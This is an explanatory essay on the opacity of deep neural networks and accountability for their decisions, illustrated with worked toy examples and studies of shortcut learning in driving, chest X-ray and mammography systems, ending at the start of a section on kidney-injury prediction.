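# The opacity of deep learning and accountability for machine decisions

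## What opacity and accountability mean

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network acquires a skill by adjusting many numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. These numbers determine what the network computes. A modern network has millions or billions of them, and hardly any corresponds to something a person would recognise as a reason. People therefore complain that deep learning is opaque, meaning that they cannot trace its decisions to understandable grounds. Accountability, by contrast, is a relation between people or organisations in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Hospitals, carmakers and lenders all use deep learning, and when a decision goes wrong, those harmed usually want both a reason and somebody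 to answer for it.

Opacity troubled researchers well before networks grew large. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a test vehicle using a camera. A person drove for a few minutes while the program adjusted the network's weights to match the driver's steering, then the network took over. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), describes training one such network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. The network then drove for about four miles, until the vehicle reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene.

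The network had learned to steer largely by the grass beside the road. Throughout training, the left side of the camera picture had shown the grassy strip between the carriageways, which appeared in the shrunken image as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The bigger the triangle, the further left the vehicle had drifted and the more it needed to turn right. Training had therefore put large weights on the corners of the picture and mostly neglected the centre and bottom. Researchers now call a feature like this triangle a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. On the bridge, the grass disappeared. When Pomerleau tested the network on pictures with a guardrail where the grass should have been, its steering error more than doubled.

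Pomerleau first tried to fix the fault by adding random speckle to the training pictures. This made the steering worse, because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the only clear feature. He then wrote a routine that painted false objects into the pictures or recoloured real ones, mostly near the upper corners, so that the network could no longer rely on what appeared there. The retrained network crossed the bridge and went on for 21.2 miles, until the road changed width. Pomerleau reasoned that more miles of ordinary training might well have failed, because bridges are rare. A network that steers by grass does a little better on most of the road and very badly on a few pictures, so its total error can still be lower.

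Decades later he described the swerve to a journalist. In that account, printed in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), he traced the swerve to the grass only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. In the thesis, the evidence is a diagram of the network's weights, with the heavy ones clustered in the corners. In both accounts he could find the cause, and a little arithmetic shows why.

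### What a network computes, and how training changes it

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

A toy network for scoring bank loan applications has two inputs, income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands. It also has two hidden units, called hidden because they sit between the input and the output. An applicant who earns 30,000 a year and owes 20,000 has inputs of 3 and 2.

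- Hidden unit A computes (1 × 3) − (1 × 2) = 1. The sum is positive, so A passes on 1.
- Hidden unit B computes (−1 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 1, and also passes on 1.
- The output unit computes (1 × A) − (2 × B) + 0.5 = −0.5.

The bank lends when the score is above zero, so it refuses her. With debts of 18,000 she would have scored 0.5 and got the loan. Anyone can work out the reason by hand. Unit B switches on once debt exceeds half of income, and the output unit gives it double weight against the applicant. The "simple nonlinear function" keeps B off when an applicant's debt is below that level.

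Nobody chose those weights by hand, or at least nobody would in a real network. Suppose the bank continues training, and the next record concerns a past borrower with exactly the same income and debt who repaid in full. The score for such a person ought to have been, say, 1. The network gave −0.5, which is 1.5 too low. An algorithm called backpropagation now works backwards from the output and calculates, for each weight, how fast the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Take half the squared error as the quantity to reduce. For the weight from income to unit A, the slope is the error (−1.5) times the weight from A to the output (1) times the input (3), or −4.5. Gradient descent then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01:

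new weight = 1 − 0.01 × (−4.5) = 1.045

The same rule changes A's weight on debt from −1 to −0.97, B's two weights from −1 and 2 to −1.09 and 1.94, the output weights from 1 and −2 to 1.015 and −1.985, and the constant from 0.5 to 0.515. With the new values, the borrower's score is about 0.52. One record has changed all seven parameters, and if this update had happened a day before the applicant applied, she would have received her loan.

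In practice the program averages the slopes over a new small batch of records before each step, and it usually goes through the whole collection many times. ALVINN learned in much the same way, with the driver's steering as the correct answer. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes a network with 960 inputs, one for each point in a 30 by 32 picture, four hidden units, and 30 outputs ranging from a sharp left turn to a sharp right. Waibel counts 3,994 weights in the lecture slides *ALVINN*.

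Since then engineers have built networks with many hidden layers, and most of the systems people now call opaque come from four approaches. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over an image and combines what they detect, layer by layer. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, updating an internal state as it goes. Transfer learning, a training method more than an architecture, takes a model already trained on one task (the pre-trained model) and adapts it to another with further training (fine-tuning). A transformer, the design behind today's language models, weighs each part of the input against the others.

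### Opaque to whom, and about what

The word "opaque" covers several different complaints. The sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), and the refused loan can illustrate each. The first is secrecy. The bank knows how its scoring works but doesn't disclose it, either to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second is lack of technical skill. If the bank published all its code and weights, most applicants still wouldn't understand them. The third is a mismatch between mathematics in a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. Even the bank's own data scientists, with full access and years of training, may examine a large network and find nothing they would call a reason for the refusal.

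A court order can end secrecy, and the applicant can hire an expert to make up for the skill she lacks, but neither does much about the mismatch. The toy network above has no mismatch because it has only seven numbers, yet it would still be completely opaque to the applicant if the bank refused to show it to her.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output. Opacity is shallow when only the person affected does not know and the institution could find out if it wanted to. In standard opacity, the analysts do not know either. Opacity is deep when even the analysts' best efforts could not remove it. These distinctions are useful because the phrase "black box" can suggest that a system is equally opaque to everyone. A bank that tells a customer "the system decided" may be unable to explain the decision because of a mathematical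 limit, or it may prefer not to look.

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) offers the most exact vocabulary for the opacity that remains when experts have full access. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters. In Søgaard's example, a doctor who has diagnosed cancer might point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or might say that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer. An inference-opaque network leaves people without the first kind of reason, which is drawn from the case at hand, and a training-opaque network leaves them without the second, which is drawn from experience. Søgaard also argues that the two kinds of opacity have different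 causes.

The words "in general" matter in the definition of inference-opacity because an expert may explain one striking failure and still have no overall account of the network. Pomerleau, who insisted in his thesis that neural networks "are not just black boxes", got further, but he needed a chapter to analyze four hidden units. He began by printing the weights as pictures, which helped because each weight from the input corresponded to a spot in the camera image. Some units plainly detected a road on the left, or the edge of a road. One had a column of large weights down the far right that he called puzzling and could not fit to his interpretation.

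Pomerleau then varied the position and heading of the road in the input, recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded, and multiplied that response by the unit's weight to the correct steering output. Two of the four units worked against the correct output almost everywhere. He could not explain this until he looked at the incorrect outputs too and found that these units were suppressing them. He called the method sensitivity analysis and acknowledged that it requires a feature of the input that an experimenter can vary smoothly. Roads have position and heading, but he doubted that speech or handwriting would offer such a feature.

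A determined graduate student mostly worked out how a network of about 4,000 weights performed a task with unusually regular geometry. This is decent evidence that inference-opacity comes in degrees, but much weaker evidence about networks a million times larger.

In the loan example, training-opacity means that nobody could reliably identify which past loans led to the applicant's refusal, even with the bank's entire archive. In the arithmetic above, a record shifts the weights only to the extent that the network gets it wrong at that moment. Had the network already scored the repaid loan at 1, the error would have been zero and the record would have changed nothing. A record's influence therefore depends on the weights when the network processes it, and those weights depend on every earlier record and on the random starting values. As Søgaard points out, two networks that start from different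 random values will learn from different records, even with the same data in the same order. Shuffling the data has the same effect.

Pomerleau's case was easier in this respect too, because a person can name the cause, which was two miles of road with grass all along one side.

### Who answers, and to whom

The applicant may instead want the bank to defend its decision to someone with power over it, which is accountability in the strict sense. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned. Much later the direction reversed, and those in authority had to account to the public.

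The standard modern definition of accountability comes from the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

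Suppose the applicant takes her refusal to a financial ombudsman. The bank has to hand over its records of her case, and the ombudsman can ask why debts of 20,000 should rule out somebody who earns 30,000. The ombudsman then makes a finding, which may lead to a new decision on the loan, a payment or bad publicity. Posting the scoring formula on a website would only have made the bank transparent. Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it, since nobody in particular has to scrutinise what the bank posts. An ombudsman who could only listen would not be enough either, because this definition requires that consequences be possible, although the forum need not impose them. Bovens writes "consequences" where others write "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

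In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) compare Bovens's definition of accountability with several others, including one by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. Lindberg's definition gives the forum a right to punish an actor for failing to give an account, separate from any right to punish the conduct itself. Under this definition, a bank with an opaque scoring system could be punished for failing to explain a refusal, even if the refusal was sound, whereas Bovens's forum would also judge the refusal. The paper adds that all these definitions presuppose causation, because someone has to establish who or what caused an outcome before anyone can answer for it.

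Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bovens's definition to software in government and argues that the actors remain the people and organisations that build, buy and use the system, not the network itself. She adds that in government the software usually produces a recommendation for an official who makes the final decision, so a proper account has to cover both how the system reached its recommendation and what the official did with it. The same holds at the bank if a loan officer saw the score of −0.5 and signed the letter, since the officer may have weighed the score against the rest of the file or may have signed with little review.

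Busuioc divides the accountability process into information, explanation and consequences. Opacity obstructs information and explanation. It does not obviously prevent consequences, since a regulator can fine a bank whose model nobody understands.

Accountability also differs from explanation. An explanation is a piece of information, and anyone with access to the system can produce one. A journalist with a copy of the toy network could work out that the applicant was refused because her debts were above 19,000, the limit at her income, but the bank would still not have answered to anyone. Müller gives the example of a refused credit card and observes that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want a justification as well as a cause. The 19,000 threshold is a cause. It is for the bank to say whether that threshold is a fair reason to refuse someone who earns 30,000, because examining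 the network's weights cannot settle the question.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could control. If the analyst who trained the network followed good practice and the manager who approved it had good reason to trust it, nobody may deserve blame for a bad loan refusal. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The ombudsman can still summon the bank, because the bank has a duty as the lender to account for the refusal, even if no individual is found to be at fault.

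Someone is legally liable if the law makes them pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Liability overlaps a good deal with accountability, since a court is one of the most common forums for holding someone to account, but each can occur alone. The bank might settle the applicant's claim without explaining its decision, or it might owe her its reasons even though the refusal was lawful. The computer scientist Zoubin Ghahramani told Scientific American that in many countries a bank that denies a loan is legally required to give a reason, and that a deep-learning algorithm might be unable to provide one.

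Pomerleau both traced ALVINN's fault and answered for it. He had built the network, trained it and put it on the highway. He traced its failure to its reliance on roadside grass, and wrote it up for a doctoral committee that could question him and withhold his degree. Few organisations that use deep networks are arranged this way. The engineer who could trace a decision may work for a supplier in another country, and the company that has to answer for it may never have seen the weights. A harmful decision by such a system therefore raises the questions of whether anyone can trace it to its grounds and whom a forum can compel to answer for it. Answering one of these questions may not help to answer the other.

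## A convolutional network that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Pneumonia can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, so a program that reads chest X-rays has to recognise the same cloudy patch in many positions. ALVINN's design would have suited this task badly, because each of its hidden units had a separate weight for every pixel in the camera image. A convolutional network instead learns small filters, often only three pixels by three, and slides each one across the whole image, performing the same calculation at each position.

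### From pixels to a diagnosis

Suppose a small strip of an X-ray shows a bright rib crossing dark lung, and brighter pixels have higher numbers. The filter has −1s down its left side and 1s down its right.

```
strip of the X-ray              filter
10  10  80  80  10  10          -1   0   1
10  10  80  80  10  10          -1   0   1
10  10  80  80  10  10          -1   0   1
```

At the far left, the filter covers the first three columns. The program multiplies each pixel by the filter number on top of it and adds the results to get 3 × (80 − 10) = 210. One step to the right gives 210 again, and the next two steps give −210 each. As in the loan example, the network turns negative sums into zero, leaving 210, 210, 0, 0. Researchers call such a grid a feature map because it records where the filter's pattern appears. This filter responds to the rib's left edge, where dark turns to bright,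 but not to the right one.

Most convolutional networks then shrink the map by pooling. A common version keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, so the row above becomes 210, 0. The smaller map no longer shows exactly where the edge was, which is useful because patients stand in slightly different places.

The filters in the second layer slide over these feature maps. If the first layer has 64 filters, a three-by-three filter in the second layer needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and it responds to some combination of edges and textures. Each further layer combines the previous layer's outputs over a wider area of the image, until one unit may respond to something the size of a heart. Training sets all the filters' weights, as in the loan network.

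A person can understand the edge filter at a glance. DenseNet-121, the convolutional design used in most of the experiments below, has 121 layers and about seven million parameters. It reduces an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of seven by seven cells, with 1,024 numbers for each cell, and computes its diagnosis from those numbers. An expert could print every multiplication between a given pixel and the final score, but somewhere in the middle layers the calculations would stop being interpretable. The 600th of the 1,024 numbers, for example, is large when a certain mixture of hundreds of earlier patterns appears, and such mixtures usually have no name.

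### What the pneumonia network learned

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that did well at one hospital would do well at another. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one DenseNet-121 on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai's and a third on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

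The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
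| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH test images alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single site. It did much better than those networks only when the test set mixed images from the two hospitals.

The explanation is that 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2 percent at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports also applied the pneumonia label more liberally. Across the two collections, Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the X-rays labelled as pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80 percent of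 the X-rays without that label. Anyone who knew only which hospital an X-ray came from could therefore rank most pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone, and it scored 0.861.

A network could use this shortcut only if the image revealed the hospital. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95 percent) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a network built for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

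A network may be able to recognise a hospital and still diagnose from the lungs, so none of this proves that the pneumonia network took the shortcut. An experiment with the training data gives better evidence. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5 percent with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and only 0.641 in Indiana. As the difference in rates grew, the network's scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict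 pneumonia.

The researchers made class activation maps to see which parts of an image the network used to recognise the hospital. These maps are calculated from the last set of feature maps, which are seven-by-seven grids. In the simplest such network, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the grids' averages. Because averaging and adding can be done in either order, one can also calculate the weighted sum for each cell to see how much it contributed. With two grids weighted 2 and −1, a corner cell with values of 3 and 1 contributes 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, while a lung cell with values of 1 and 2 contributes 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The program stretches this small grid over the X-ray as a layer of colour, in which the corner appears brighter than the lung.

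The corners did light up in the real maps, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and its appearance differs between hospitals. Removing the token would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. The researchers suspected that subtle differences in image processing or file compression were the cause. Somebody eventually looked through the images from the wards and the emergency department by eye and noticed that the two used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed.

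The investigators established what the network relied on, much as Pomerleau had with the grass, without interpreting its 6,963,081 parameters. They changed the training data and observed the effect on the score. They still could not say why the network gave a particular patient a particular score.

### Heat maps and their tests

When COVID-19 arrived, several groups published networks that appeared to detect it on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from the same kind of data. The 408 positive images came from an online collection that volunteers had compiled largely from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. At new hospitals, the network lost half of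 its predictive performance.

To find the clues, they used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. The basic version reuses backpropagation, but keeps the weights fixed and calculates how fast the score would change with each pixel. The loan network is small enough for us to do this by hand. For applicants close to the one the bank refused, its arithmetic simplifies to 3 × income − 5 × debt + 0.5. The slope is 3 for income and −5 for debt, so a saliency map would colour debt more strongly.

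DeGrave and colleagues used a refinement that averages such slopes while blending each X-ray in from a set of reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. This prompted the researchers to swap the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, which gave much stronger evidence than the maps. The negative patient's predicted odds of having COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, and the positive patient's fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

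They also found that testing at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Their networks recognised a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray beam had passed through the chest, about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If men were more likely to test positive at both places, a network could keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital by recognising sex, without learning anything about the disease.

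Many medical papers print the map without doing the swap, but a map can look convincing whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains what a network learned, destroying the learning should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map each time. The maps made from plain slopes and from Grad-CAM, a popular relative of the class activation map, changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back to the pixels, still produced nearly the same picture of a bird when every weight was random.

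They then shuffled the labels on a set of training images, so that the labels no longer matched the images, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted the strokes of a handwritten digit, as though the network had used them to recognise the digit. The method's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training, like the rib filter above. A doctor shown such a map sees the outline of an organ and may well find it persuasive.

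*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the random-weights test to eight saliency methods on chest X-ray networks. The researchers also checked whether the maps marked the diseased area and whether separately trained networks produced similar maps. Every method failed at least one criterion. For collapsed lungs, they averaged all the outlines of diseased areas in their training and validation data into one map, which they used for every patient. This map marked the disease at least as well as seven of the eight methods did. The exception, XRAI, failed the random-weights test.

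Guided backpropagation passed that test here, though it had failed in the earlier study. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if randomising the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would, so the result depends partly on their criterion. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, which doesn't establish that the map is faithful.

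Newer tests measure faithfulness more directly. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) describes covering each of an X-ray's 256 patches in turn to see whether the ones a map marks as important change the answer. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed this test and two others that checked location, a better result than older studies would suggest. Every medical vision-language model in the audit, a type that handles both text and images, failed at least one of the three. Covering patches can distort the result, however, if each patch is filled with one fixed value, a problem that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) traces through earlier research. A flat grey square is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change simply because the image looks unusual.

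Doctors have not found saliency maps very helpful. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist checked 150 maps from a convolutional network that read three-dimensional scans. Of these, 37 highlighted the correct slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. Surgeons who compared several kinds of explanation in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest score for effectiveness. One complained that the maps showed where the system was looking but not whether it was confident.

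### A signal nobody could locate

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a signal that, unlike a metal token, nobody could locate on a map. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from a scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

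The researchers then tried to find out how the networks were predicting race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. The networks might have been using bone density, which differs somewhat on average between Black and white patients, so the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels to remove it. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96. Blanking out each ninth of the picture in turn made little difference, and in most cases one ninth by itself was nearly enough. The researchers also filtered out the broad shapes and kept only the finest texture, and the networks could still predict race when no anatomy was visible. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of this work, admitted that the researchers could no longer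 tell that some of these pictures were X-rays.

This is a very clear case of inference-opacity. The researchers had the weights, the images and plenty of radiologists, but they did not find an explanation.

A network may encode patients' race even if nobody trained it to recognise race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze its filters and retrained only the last layer to predict race. The retrained network had an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. If such a network misdiagnosed people because it relied on race, a radiologist checking its work against the same image would have no way to notice.

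Later evidence on whether diagnostic networks actually use the racial signal is more reassuring. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews several follow-up studies. Part of the signal lies in the overall distribution of greys, which is enough to predict race without any anatomy, and part comes from how the technician positioned the patient. In one of those studies, a network trained on a single disease encoded race about as strongly as one trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that its medical training had taught it little or no racial shortcut. Another study had found that networks missed disease more often in Black patients, but such gaps tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

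Sutariya and Petersen also tested a simple remedy, cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. At an outside hospital, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic AUC barely changed (0.742 to 0.738). On new patients from the training hospital, cropping did not reduce the race signal. Cropping may be worth doing, but its effect is small.

Other recent work suggests that shortcuts remain common. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports that networks used sex and race as shortcuts when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The researchers had deliberately unbalanced the training data, so the result shows that networks can learn these shortcuts, but not how often they do. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that makes realistic changes to real chest X-rays, and its tests indicate that leading diagnostic models may still rely on shortcuts.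 One well-known shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that has learned to spot the tube does well in testing but misses emergency patients who haven't had one inserted yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines this kind of shortcut in a newer medical model, and its manual review also found quality problems in large public datasets.

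Better data helps up to a point. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one suspected shortcut. They found giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast in a public COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had compiled, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method finds only shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. DeGrave and colleagues had also tried a more careful dataset, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, but their networks still did well on test images from the same source as their training data and poorly on images from other sources.

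### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 for testing such networks more rigorously instead of trying to explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from breast cancer patients because of a plausible theory of how the disease spreads, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. In London's view, medical knowledge of causes is so patchy that a well-run trial is usually more trustworthy than an explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people can understand it, the hospital will miss diagnoses and harm patients.

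Critics often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where most of them survived. Its developers chose a less accurate model whose weights they could inspect and correct, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models in high-stakes decisions generally. London replies that the network was right about who was likely to die under normal care, but that using it to decide who needed care would be a mistake, because that could not be learned from the data. In London's view, regulators should therefore approve a system only for the exact task on which it has been shown to work, after tests on data from varied settings and a trial against current practice, and should require continued checks afterwards.

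Under these rules, the pneumonia network would never have reached a patient, because testing it on the Indiana images exposed its flaw. Shortcuts that work at every hospital are harder to catch. A chest drain looks much the same everywhere, so a network that relies on it could pass at every hospital that tests it on old X-rays. A trial that followed untreated patients would probably reveal the problem, and London asks for such trials. But the comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks, because a tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a network's output can shift when a hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it compresses files. The continued checks would have to be frequent enough to detect these shifts.

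A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening comes close to meeting London's demanding standard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them detect suspicious areas.

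The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20 percent worse, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit. A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial did not establish a decrease. Radiologists working with AI had fewer mammograms to read and caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. In both groups, 98.5 percent of healthy women were correctly cleared.

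This is excellent evidence for a health service choosing between the two arrangements, and no heat map could replace it, but it may not tell an individual patient what she wants to know. Suppose the software sends a woman's mammogram to a single radiologist, who sees nothing, and a tumour appears a year later. About 80 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, against a little over 90 in the control group. The difference could mean that AI support spared about ten women a missed cancer and harmed nobody. It could also mean that it spared thirty, while twenty others had cancers that two radiologists would have caught. Because the totals would be the same in both cases, she cannot tell from them whether two radiologists would have caught her cancer.

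Subgroup results narrow the question somewhat. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, detection was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without. But researchers can only check subgroups they have thought of, and the race experiments suggest that networks can respond to traits nobody has considered. The trial also does not show whether the software assigned an image to a single reader because of the woman's breast tissue or because of something about the machine that took the image.

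The control group's radiologists missed about a quarter of cancers, and a radiologist who overlooked a tumour may be able to say little more than that it didn't stand out. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act alone, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The woman could ask that radiologist what the image showed and ask the clinic to defend its use of the software, but neither could necessarily tell her why the software had sent her scan to only one reader.

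## A recurrent network that warns of kidney injury

A hospital patient's record, unlike a mammogram, grows by the hour as staff add blood tests, drug doses and blood pressure readings. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can develop during a hospital stay. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, but by then the damage is often hard to reverse. To predict the injury earlier, a program has to combine information from different times, such as this morning's blood test and a drug the patient received three days ago, which recurrent networks are designed to do.

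### Carrying the past forward

The internal state that a recurrent network carries from step to step is a set of numbers called the hidden state. The network computes each new state from the previous one and the new input:

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that step, W and U are weights set by training, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The same W and U apply at every step, so the network can process a hospital stay of any length.

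Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, W is 0.5, U is 1, and f turns negative sums into zero, as in the loan example. Each step covers six hours. In the first step, the patient receives a drug that can harm the kidneys, and this enters the network as 1. Nothing happens in the second step. Creatinine rises slowly in the third and fourth, and each rise enters as 1.

- Step 1: 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1
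- Step 2: 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5
- Step 3: 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.25
- Step 4: 0.5 × 1.25 + 1 = 1.625

The hospital has set the alarm to sound at 1.6, so it sounds at step 4, when the score reaches 1.625. The last blood test contributed 1 to that score, the one before it 0.5, and the drug only 0.125, because its effect halved at every step. Yet without the drug the score would have been 1.5, and the alarm would not have sounded. Removing either blood test would also have kept the score below 1.6, so the alarm can't be attributed to any single entry.

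How long an early entry survives depends on W and on the entries that follow it. If W were 0.9, the drug would still contribute 0.73 at step 4. With W at 0.5, if the second block had contained a reassuring test, entered as −1, the sum at step 2 would have been −0.5. The function f turns that into zero, so the drug would have had no effect on later steps.

In a real network, the state holds hundreds of numbers and W mixes all of them at every step, so the drug dose doesn't stay in a separate place where somebody could find it.

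Simple recurrent networks are also hard to train on long sequences. With W at 0.5, an entry from 20 blocks (five days) ago has about a millionth of its original effect. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so training gets almost no signal about how to use that entry. With W at 1.5, the effect would grow more than 3,000-fold. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) explains that engineers can handle this growth by capping the slopes, but that the fading required a different design, the LSTM (long short-term memory).

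An LSTM adds a second set of numbers, called memory cells, and controls them with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step from the new input and the previous state. The forget gate multiplies the cell's old content, so despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything. The input gate sets how much new content to add, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 still holds about 82 percent of its original content after 20 steps.

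The gates make it harder to trace a decision. In the toy network, anyone can calculate how fast the drug's effect fades, because W never changes. In an LSTM, the rate depends on everything else in the record, so Monday's dose may still matter on Friday for one patient but no longer matter by Tuesday for another.

### DeepMind's predictor

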